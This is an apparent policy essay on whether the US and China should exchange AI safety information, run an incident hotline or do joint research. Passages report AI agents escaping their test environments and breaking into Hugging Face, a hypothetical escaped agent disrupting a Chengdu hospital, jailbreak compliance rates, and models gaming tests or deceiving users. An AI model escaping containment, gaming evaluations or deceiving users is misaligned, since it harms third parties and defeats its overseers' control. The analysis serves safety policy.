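The United States can restrict chip exports to China and still seek its cooperation on AI safety, because it can want Chinese AI to be both less capable and less likely to cause an accident. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, holds roughly this view. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that even tighter export controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. The complaint about technology controls still has some force, because the United States is asking China to treat AI risk as a common problem while restricting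 the chips Chinese researchers need to study the largest models.

Beijing acts as if cooperation is possible despite the chip controls. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against new American chip restrictions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the summit still promised greater cooperation on AI.

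Some Chinese scholars go further in separating the two subjects. Sun treats chips, computing power and export controls as matters of competition, and cyberattacks, biological risks and uncontrollable agents as shared risks. He doesn't mention export controls in his May essay on cooperation. He sees a role for the UN mainly in winning wider support for the nuclear pledge and in projects such as disaster management and public health warnings.

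Chen Jing, a technology analyst in Beijing, is closer to the official line on controls. In Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), he says they may raise costs and break up supply chains, but he would let companies go ahead without waiting for governments. Global Times' *China-US co-op promising in tech, risk management* gives the recent example of Amazon, which in October began offering its cloud customers a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, with the two companies sharing the revenue. Chen also suggests a collaboration outside safety research, in which the two countries would develop AI tools for diagnosing rare diseases using methods that keep each country's patient data at home.

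### What has either side offered?

A president can call for cooperation on AI at a summit and change nothing afterwards, so a sceptic will want to know what either government has given up.

The United States has offered very little. Bessent proposed a testing exchange and an incident channel, which would require little of Washington. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI.

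Access to Mythos, the Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security holes, would have been a bigger concession. Anthropic shared it with a group that grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries to help them repair their systems, but the group included no Chinese institutions. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The US government restricts a later version, Mythos 5, to approved American users.

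Washington has meanwhile made chips harder to get. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. It requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and is meant to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. US-headquartered companies are exempt. Trump had reportedly put off even tougher limits, saying he didn't want to insult China just before the trip. The delay may have been a real concession, made to protect the summit rather than to advance AI safety.

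China's open-weight models are more useful to safety researchers than anything in the official talks, because American scientists can study them freely. But Chinese companies release them to win users at home and abroad and would presumably do so without the talks, so the releases are weak evidence of Beijing's willingness to cooperate. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see any pressure to restrict these models as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. The Chinese list of September's outcomes contains no offer of access to closed models or to records of AI failures.

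MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the talks shouldn't be a trade of concessions, because each side can benefit from sharing what it knows about risk. They see the Lima pledge as an example, since each government already had its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Chan adds that even a modest official dialogue helps on the Chinese side, because approval from the top allows others to take part.

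That reply works well for sharing practices. Joint research requires more, because a government has to pay for it, let a rival's scientists in and take the blame at home if something leaks. The two governments could start with a less demanding project by paying American and Chinese researchers to test an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 together, so that neither side had to hand over a secret model. They have not announced any such project.

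## The case against joint research with a rival

Opponents of joint research would object even to a joint test of Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, because the Chinese testers would learn the American testers' methods for finding its weaknesses. These opponents believe the United States is safer if it stays ahead of China and keeps such knowledge to itself.

Some who make these arguments don't accept that conclusion. Anthropic makes the most detailed case for keeping a lead, but supports talks with Chinese safety experts. Bessent says American companies must stay ahead, but he also runs the American side of the official dialogue.

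### A lead as protection

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) compares two imagined futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, the Chinese models are only a few months behind.

Suppose an American company builds a model that can break into most banks' computers. If China is 18 months behind, the company can hold the model back, test it, and let banks use it to repair their weak points before a Chinese company has anything similar. If China is only two months behind, the banks have just two months to make repairs, the company may skip tests for fear of losing customers to a Chinese release, and Congress may put off regulating it for fear of losing the race.

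According to Anthropic, the developers of the Firefox web browser used the AI model Mythos to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

Anthropic also thinks Chinese laboratories take less care. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results. When CAISI used a common technique for bypassing safeguards on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. "You cannot do safety from second place," Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (2026).

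Bessent takes a similar view. The Straits Times reports that on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen summit, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks.

Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Its figures on the safety of Chinese models also support the case for cooperation. A Chinese model that complies with criminals' requests endangers Americans even if American models are two years ahead, which is a reason to help Chinese laboratories improve their safeguards.

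### When safety research helps an army

Joint safety research threatens the American lead only if it also helps China build better models, and opponents think it often would. Researchers began training models on human ratings of their answers partly for safety, but the technique also helped turn erratic language models into products like ChatGPT. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that current models can teach developers "both how to build AI well and what can sometimes go wrong". He is arguing for more safety work, but opponents of joint research could cite the same point. A team that discovers why a model lies about having finished a task can train a more honest model, which customers will also find more useful.

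Opponents also say that China's laboratories are inseparable from its state and armed forces. Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion encourages technology and expertise to move between civilian industry and the military. Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as under the Communist Party's "jurisdiction and control" and says that the army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

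A Chinese scientist might want to make AI safer and still be unable to keep a discovery from the army. For example, a technique that keeps a group of AI agents on their assigned task would make office software more reliable, but could do the same for a swarm of drones.

The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that in September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models. The agencies said the Chinese government was potentially aware of this. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

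The US House of Representatives' Select Committee on China has made such theft a main concern. In June it held a hearing on Chinese economic espionage against AI. Some witnesses cautioned against broad anti-China measures, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026). On 1 December the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia "very naive about the challenge we face from China" in the committee's press release *Moolenaar* (2026).

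Neither the hearing nor the statement was about joint safety research. But the House Select Committee on China is also suspicious of Chinese models that Americans can use freely, as the title of its *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) shows. Even the Kimi K3 test would be hard to justify to its members.

The evidence about the army is a good reason to keep some techniques secret, but it is weaker evidence against any particular partner. Armies in many countries buy commercial software, and a purchase from DeepSeek doesn't show that a university group studying interpretability would pass its unpublished results to the military.

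### Promises and bargaining

The two governments could promise to use the results of joint research only for safety, but neither could easily check whether the other had kept its promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but nobody could tell from outside whether a training method that a Chinese engineer learned in a joint project had later gone into a military model. The Los Angeles Times reports that top American officials doubt whether anyone could verify or enforce any AI agreement with China.

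Supporters answer that the two countries should therefore do joint research on verification. That is a good answer for limits on chips and data centres, which an inspector can physically examine, but it doesn't help much with ideas in an engineer's head.

Opponents also fear that Beijing would use cooperation to win concessions on chips. A president who had announced a joint laboratory as a personal achievement would be reluctant to lose it, so China could threaten to withdraw whenever Washington tightened its export controls. China similarly suspended climate talks in 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

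Giving China more access to advanced chips would be a major concession. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who led the American team at Geneva and now works for Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that Chinese officials would naturally ask what safety cooperation could look like while the United States restricts their computing power.

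China has gained little from the talks so far. Washington tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit, although Trump's reported delay of tougher limits suggests that talks can affect chip policy even if Beijing doesn't demand concessions in exchange for talking.

Americans also hope that a lead in AI will give them leverage over China. Anthropic expects a large lead to help Washington win Chinese cooperation on AI. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said in May that he didn't think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead.

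Experts disagree about whether a lead has this effect. Chan told the Los Angeles Times that China appears more willing to discuss an agreement as it falls behind. In the same article, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, called it "a huge leap" to assume that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, particularly from a position it sees as weak. He doesn't oppose all contact, and described the Trump administration as "ready to engage, but rightfully cautious". China joined the September talks, as Chan would expect, but it gives up very little by joining talks that only exchange views.

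### The same suspicion in Beijing

Many people in Beijing think Americans talk about AI safety to slow China down. The evidence they cite most is Amodei's September essay, which proposed that AI companies in democracies slow down together and that their governments then try to coordinate with China. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also said no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States, and that he backed restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

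*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry took Amodei's essay as evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted to contain China and get its cooperation at the same time. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

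Xiang is right about what Amodei proposed, but it doesn't follow that safety was a pretext. Amodei first committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and then asked other companies in democracies to slow down, so his plan would restrain Americans before it restrained anyone in China. He also doesn't speak for Washington, and Trump had rejected a slowdown. Bessent gave Beijing better grounds for suspicion in May, when he told CNBC that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world".

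Chinese officials also have reason to fear that a joint test would expose weaknesses in their laboratories' models. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find software vulnerabilities on a large scale, according to The Korea Times. He was writing about hacking, but the worry also applies to joint tests. If American testers learned how to make a Chinese model misbehave, American spies could use the same method against any Chinese ministry or hospital that ran it.

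Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher whom Stan also quotes, argues that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Beijing could use this reasoning to refuse American partners, much as Americans cite military-civil fusion to refuse Chinese ones.

Some Chinese companies are already wary of American contacts. In July 2026 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission visited China, the commission's first such visit in seven years. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reports that leading technology companies declined to meet them. But the commission reports to Congress on China's military and technology, so the same companies might treat university scientists differently.

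### Does a lead make anyone more careful?

Extra time makes a model safer only if developers use it to work on safety. Amodei thinks one or two extra years spent making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger.

The American government doesn't want to give up its lead in AI by slowing down. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes Trump's reason: "whoever wins AI wins". In NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*, Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

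A company can still use a lead to gain some safety without slowing down. For example, the Firefox developers repaired their browser while Anthropic continued building new models. But if a company delays its next model for six months of testing, its lead may shrink by up to six months. A government that never lets the lead shrink can still benefit from repairs like those to Firefox, but it must give up most of the delay for testing.

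The present American lead wouldn't allow much delay. Epoch AI put the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months, far less than the one to two years Anthropic wants to reach through tighter chip controls. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Chinese think tank, has said that China will "never allow" any country to dominate AI. If China responded by racing harder, American companies would be under pressure to hurry again.

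Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the balance of power. OpenAI was one of the world's leading AI companies when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI learned of the breakout from Hugging Face. A lead helps protect against a dangerous Chinese model, but it helps against an American model that nobody can control only if the company is willing to stop.

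### How much research does the argument cover?

The argument that cooperation would shrink the lead over China applies only to research that would help China build better models. A joint study of how to measure a data centre's computing power probably wouldn't do that. The argument that cooperation would help China's army covers more research, because a list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards could help military hackers without improving any Chinese model. The fear of espionage could apply to almost any subject, since a visiting scientist might learn things unrelated to the project.

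Some members of Congress have objected to cooperation even in fields far from AI. In December 2024 the Biden administration renewed the 1979 US–China Science and Technology Agreement but limited it to basic research, such as work with earthquake sensor data. Han and Razdan report in *Seminal US-China science pact renewed for 5 years with ‘guardrails’* that the new version also strengthened provisions on researchers' safety and data sharing.

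Fourteen Republican lawmakers, including Moolenaar, had urged the administration in a letter to wait. They called the renewal "a clear attempt to tie the hands of the incoming administration", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and China renew science and tech pact*. But they wanted Trump to be free to leave the agreement or negotiate a better one, so their letter doesn't show that they would reject every joint project.

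Bessent objects to much less. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he proposed the testing exchange in his November speech, so he evidently thinks the United States can share some safety knowledge and keep its lead.

The case against joint research is strong for closed frontier models and for the security of the computers that host them, because a partner could learn something both secret and dangerous. It is much weaker for a test of Kimi K3 that uses only published methods, because the Chinese army can already read those. Opponents could still object that people who work together pick up know-how that never appears in a paper. This is true, and it is also part of why supporters want joint work, since engineers who have built a method together know better how far to trust it.

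## The case for limited exchange without joint research

Some specialists want the American and Chinese governments to regularly discuss AI risks but keep their research separate. The governments would warn each other of incidents and compare vocabulary and testing methods.

MacCarthy and Schonander make the fullest case for limited exchange in their article for Brookings. They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, to describe an exchange in which each government does what it thinks sensible and tells the other what it has learned. Because the governments make no bargain, neither has to check the other's compliance, which avoids one of the main objections to joint research.

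### How much the relationship allows

Chris McGuire thinks September's results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows. According to VOA, he told a panel that talks could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. But MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting agreements that go further, placing some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. They think limited exchange is the right design, whereas he sees it as what politics permits.

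His estimate has held up fairly well. Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. That would go beyond September's results, but neither government put it in writing. The testing exchange would also go further, if it happens. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

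Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, offers a more self-interested reason to talk. Quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she says talks show Americans where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed there. Without them, she asks, how could the United States understand China's vulnerability, "much less how to exploit it"?

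This argument might persuade an American who dislikes cooperation, but it would worry a Chinese official. An official who read Chu's remark would have good reason to send diplomats with prepared statements instead of engineers. The Chinese delegation would also learn about American AI, so Washington gains an advantage only if its people learn more than they reveal.

### How an incident channel could work

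The September texts that set up the channel contain no operating rules. Experts have suggested some, and a hypothetical case shows how they might fit together.

In a hypothetical incident, an American company is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks online by itself. The agent escapes its test environment, enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu and locks staff out of patient records. It is 10 a.m. in Chengdu and 9 p.m. the previous day in Washington. The hospital's engineers can see only an attack coming from American IP addresses.

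*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes an incident within the United States in which two AI models broke into Hugging Face. It identifies one as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol; the other was even more capable. A Chinese open-source model offered a way to defend against such attacks, so AI systems from both countries were already involved in the same incident.

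Washington can't warn Beijing about an AI agent it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The reporting deadline would have to be short, because a report that arrived a month later would be too late to help a hospital affected by the incident.

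Even under a strict duty to report, a company can't report a loss of control it hasn't noticed. When OpenAI's agents broke out, for example, OpenAI had to learn of it from Hugging Face. The channel should therefore also let Chinese staff call first and ask whether any American company has lost control of an agent.

**Officials decide whether to call.** The two governments would need to agree on which incidents warrant a call. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Under that rule, Washington would call as soon as it knew the agent was inside the hospital's network. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, they might wait until doctors had lost the records. Stan reports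 that before the September summit the United States proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats, and an incident at one hospital might not.

Triolo's rule gives the earliest warning, but it could produce so many calls about trivial break-ins that staff stop taking them seriously. A narrower version might require a call whenever an agent enters a hospital, power station or similar facility, even if it has done no damage. Standards bodies' definitions of an AI incident could help with the wording, but the two governments would still have to choose which facilities to list.

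Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They would have to understand server logs and be reachable at night. United Daily News reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the dialogue together. They can approve a channel, but they would need technical staff to handle questions such as which connection a hospital should block.

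The staff would also need a common vocabulary before anything went wrong. Because *anquan* is such a broad word, a message about an "AI *anquan* incident" could describe an accident or an attack, and the recipient would most need to know which. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose proposals appear in AI Safety in China, wants the two countries to discuss terminology for AI risks and warns that people could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

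The hospital needs to know that the intruder is an AI agent, when it escaped, which addresses it is using and whether the company can stop it. The warning would be just as useful if American officials left out the model's weights, the instructions the company gave it and an account of how it got out of the test environment.

The hardest question is how much to say about the flaw that let the agent into the hospital. If American hospitals run the same software, a full description would help the Chengdu engineers repair their network, but Chinese hackers could also use it to enter an American one. The Americans could first tell the hospital which server to disconnect, and describe the flaw once the software's maker has released a fix. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

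Chinese officials would also have to believe what they were told on the call. An American spy agency that had attacked the hospital might give the same explanation. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

The Americans could help by making a claim that the hospital can check, such as that the company will shut the agent down at 10:40. The hospital's engineers could then watch whether the traffic stops. An attacker could also announce a shutdown and carry it out, but would have to give up the attack. The shutdown still wouldn't prove that the agent had copied no records or left no hidden way back in, so the Americans might also have to hand over the part of the agent's log that covers its time in the hospital.

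**Leaders should be involved only when necessary.** Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The technical staff could probably handle the Chengdu case themselves, but the presidents would need to speak if the agent spread to the computers that control the city's electricity or if Chinese commanders began treating the intrusion as the start of an American cyberattack.

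Suppose instead that a criminal in Ohio had rented the agent and used it to attack a target in Chengdu for ransom. Because the attack would be deliberate, different facts would be useful. The company might know who the customer was, and American police would have to decide how much to tell their Chinese counterparts about a suspect. The US government could still use the channel to say that it had not ordered the attack, but the channel would be no use if it had.

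### What the two sides could say about testing

Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices could happen before any such accident. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit it to a few technical problems: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could catastrophically damage infrastructure. They would include methods for keeping models inside safe environments, which might have kept the agent away from Chengdu. They would exclude access to American models because Triolo calls it "politically radioactive".

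A tester can describe a method without handing over dangerous test material. If a test measures whether a model can help someone make a virus more infectious, for example, the answer key would itself be useful to a terrorist. A developer who saw the questions could also train a model to refuse those particular ones, so that it passed the test while remaining dangerous.

Testers could keep both secret and still tell each other:

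- what kinds of task the test covers, and how experts checked the answers
- whether the model could search the web, run code or use other tools
- whether testers tried to get around the model's safeguards, and for how long
- how many times they asked each question
- what score would make them advise against release.

The number of attempts alone can change what a test result means. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time. If the attempts are independent, a tester who asks once has a 2% chance of seeing that answer, while a tester who asks 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Chinese and American testers could both report that this model had passed, even though a terrorist could still get the answer by asking repeatedly.

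The two sides could practise on safe substitutes, such as questions about a harmless bacterium or a simulated hospital network with invented patients. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University would include red-teaming in the exchange. Her demand for reciprocity would in practice require American testers to describe their methods as fully as they expected Chinese testers to.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would start with an even more limited exchange. He told VOA that the realistic short-term goal is for the countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do about them within its own system.

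### Do warnings make anything safer?

A call about the Chengdu agent comes after the agent has escaped. It may save some of the hospital's records, but it does not make the next agent easier to control. In an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system.

Supporters of limited exchange can answer that each government could use what it learns to set better rules at home. If American staff told their Chinese counterparts that an agent had escaped through a software installation tool, Chinese regulators could order their own companies to check for the same weakness. This benefit depends on regulators wanting to act, because a government that hears about a better test in a parallel exchange is free to ignore it.

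Abiri's objection is therefore strong against an incident channel alone, but weaker against one combined with a testing exchange. Joint research wouldn't fully answer the objection either, because companies could ignore a method that American and Chinese scientists had invented together.

### Would anyone answer?

The record of military crisis lines gives Americans reason to doubt that China would use an AI channel in a crisis. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended the military hotline in August 2022, after then-House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have rarely used it since.

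In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The Pentagon said it immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and that China declined. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Contacts have improved since then. American and Chinese defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. UA.News calls this the working group's first meeting, while Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls it the fourth. The two navies also met in Shanghai later that month to review rules for encounters at sea and in the air. These meetings are encouraging, but they took place while relations were good, and in 2022 Beijing cancelled the maritime talks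 too.

An AI channel might survive a quarrel better than a military one, because the country under attack would badly want the information. China had little to gain from hearing Austin explain why the United States had shot down its balloon, but Chinese officials would have an obvious reason to take a call about an attack while patients were waiting in Chengdu.

Chinese officials would have less reason to use the hotline if a Chinese AI agent had entered a hospital's computer systems in Cleveland. They would have to admit that a Chinese company had lost control of its system, perhaps in the middle of a dispute over Taiwan, and American politicians might use the admission to demand sanctions. American officials would be just as tempted to keep quiet about an American agent. Regular test calls could show that the line worked and was staffed, but not that either government would volunteer bad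 news.

### Would either side trust the other's results?

If the United States or China tests its own models in secret and announces that all of them are safe, scientists in the other country have little reason to believe it.

For open-weight models, teams working separately can solve much of this problem. An American team and a Chinese team could each download Kimi K3, test it at home and compare results. Suppose the Americans got it to comply with 40 out of 100 malicious requests and the Chinese with only five. The teams could compare how many attempts they made and which tricks they used, and each could rerun the other's procedure in its own laboratory with its own questions. If the gap disappeared, both would have more reason to trust the method.

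The approach doesn't work for the strongest American models, because Chinese researchers can't download them. MacCarthy and Schonander can reply that the exchange doesn't depend on trust, since neither government promises anything in return for the other's results. A Chinese official who distrusts an American test report can ignore it. But an agreement of the kind McGuire favours, with limits on what each side could build, would require evidence about closed models that both governments believed, and separate testing wouldn't provide it.

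## How much capability shared safety research gives away

Supporters and opponents of joint research disagree about capability leakage, in which shared safety work makes a rival's AI more capable. There are expert opinions on how large the leakage would be, one famous example and several mathematical models, but apparently no one has measured what one country has gained from another this way.

### Four risks of joint work

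Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of doing safety research with a rival:

- It could advance AI everywhere. A team that stops an AI agent from losing track of its instructions has also built a more capable agent.
- It could advance the rival in particular. If American testers teach their Chinese colleagues something that Americans already know, only China gains.
- It could expose other sensitive information. To estimate how much damage an AI-run cyberattack could do to a country's power grid, researchers need to know where the grid is weak.
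- It could give a partner an opening for sabotage or misuse. A partner might hide a backdoor, a secret way into a system, in software that the two sides wrote together.

They then rate each risk for four areas of technical work.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
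| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols get the lowest ratings because they mostly record what both sides already know. American and Chinese officials could agree on a form for reporting AI incidents without opening up a model or discovering anything new. Each government might push for rules that suit its own companies, but that wouldn't give away any capability.

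Verification is nearly as safe, since it confirms a claim about a system without improving the system, and the two sides can decide in advance which facts to check. Most of the remaining danger comes from the equipment. Engineers who design a meter for computing power may need to know how the other side's chips work, and an inspector who reads the meter at a data centre will also see how the building is protected. A dishonest partner could also rig the meter. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

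Infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for almost anything, although partners on a shared computing cluster would have a better chance of noticing misuse.

Evaluations can leak capability because testers have to find out the most a model can do, and the methods they use to get its best performance may also work in ordinary use. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their reasoning models. A test of weapons knowledge also lets anyone trying to build a model with that knowledge measure their progress. Tests for false or biased answers are much less sensitive.

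All 16 ratings are expert judgements, which the paper's 22 authors based on what each kind of work involves. They did not test any model before and after a joint project, or define "minimal" and "moderate" numerically. None of the authors lists a Chinese institution, so the ratings may miss what Chinese officials would worry about most. The authors also did not study the benefits of each area, so a government can't tell from the table whether a moderate risk is worth taking. They don't advise against joint work on infrastructure or evaluations, and they did not rate explainability research.

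A rating for a whole area also hides differences within it. Evaluations, for example, include joint tests of whether a model gives biased answers and joint tests of whether it helps with nerve agents, and a government could easily allow the first and forbid the second.

### Human-feedback training

Critics' best example of leakage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Bucknall and colleagues also cite. People compare two of a model's answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model to predict what people will prefer, then trains the first model to write answers that the second scores highly.

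If raters prefer a refusal to a recipe for a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse. But raters also prefer clear, relevant answers, so the same training makes the model more pleasant to use. A developer can't easily get one effect without the other, because both come from the same ratings.

Some researchers saw the problem before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) used the term "capabilities externalities" for capability gains that are a side effect of safety work. It noted that companies already used human feedback to improve search, advertising and translation, and recommended that safety researchers report such side effects alongside their safety results. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on improving human feedback, conceded that further progress could make other AI systems more capable and bring the dangers of advanced AI closer.

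Human-feedback training shows that a safety method can have great commercial value, but it is weaker evidence that safety methods make models better at everything. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that the training made models somewhat worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Users still got a model that did more of what they asked. Opponents can fairly reply that armies also want models that do what they ask. Bucknall and colleagues account for this by including a system's greater fitness for use in the risk of advancing AI.

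However, a joint project gives away only what the rival would not have learned anyway. If American scientists were about to publish a method, working on it with Chinese scientists would mainly give China a head start of a few months. China would gain much more if the Americans had planned to keep the method secret.

### What researchers have measured since 2025

Recent studies of safety training often find that it makes models less capable, an effect researchers call the safety tax. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Training a model to reason better made it less safe. Further training on safe answers restored its safety, but the model then reasoned less well. The study compared two sets of safety examples, and the one that improved safety more also reduced the model's general ability more.

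*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the fall in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. If a model solves 80% of a set of problems before the training and 74% afterwards, the tax is six percentage points.

Researchers are trying to eliminate the safety tax. *SAVeR²* selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model only for verifiable results. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other attempts, including one that leaves the parts of a model most important for reasoning unchanged. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving or flattering users. The best methods greatly reduced the bad behaviour and largely preserved general capability. The size of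 the tax therefore varies, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall when the other rises.

It can also be hard to tell whether a safety score reflects safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general capability, so a developer can appear to have made a model safer when it has only made it more capable. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than a general gain in capability would predict. This suggests that some safety knowledge is separate enough from capability to share.

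If a Chinese laboratory adopted a method with a safety tax, its models would become safer and slightly worse at reasoning, and even opponents of joint research should welcome that. But the laboratory would have little reason to adopt such a method, because it might lose customers. It would be much more willing to adopt a method like human-feedback training, which makes the product better. The safety methods a rival is most likely to use may therefore be the ones that add most to its capabilities, which makes projects that are both harmless and effective harder to find than supporters sometimes suggest.

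All these studies are about how safety training affects a model. They don't estimate how many months a rival country would gain from learning the method.

A joint project could at least leave out each side's strongest models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* scores safety papers by how much they relied on advances in capability. Only 1.9% of the papers from 2025 depended on frontier capabilities, down from 6.5% in 2023. The share was 7.3% among the most cited quarter of papers. Evaluation papers relied on capable models much more than theoretical papers, which is another reason joint work on evaluations would be more delicate.

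### A simple rule for sharing

A government that leads in AI has to weigh a safer rival against a smaller lead. As an illustration, suppose that it gains by sharing a safety method if

q × D > k × V

Here q is how much the method lowers the probability of an accident in the rival's AI, and D is the loss the accident would cause the leader. On the other side, k is how many months of lead the leader gives up, and V is the value of each month.

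Suppose the United States could share a technique for controlling AI agents that would lower the probability of a Chinese accident by half a percentage point (q = 0.005). The accident would cost the United States 1,000 units, where a unit could be a billion dollars. Sharing would shorten its lead by half a month (k = 0.5), and it values each month at 4 units. The expected gain is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 units and the loss is 0.5 × 4 = 2 units, so it should share.

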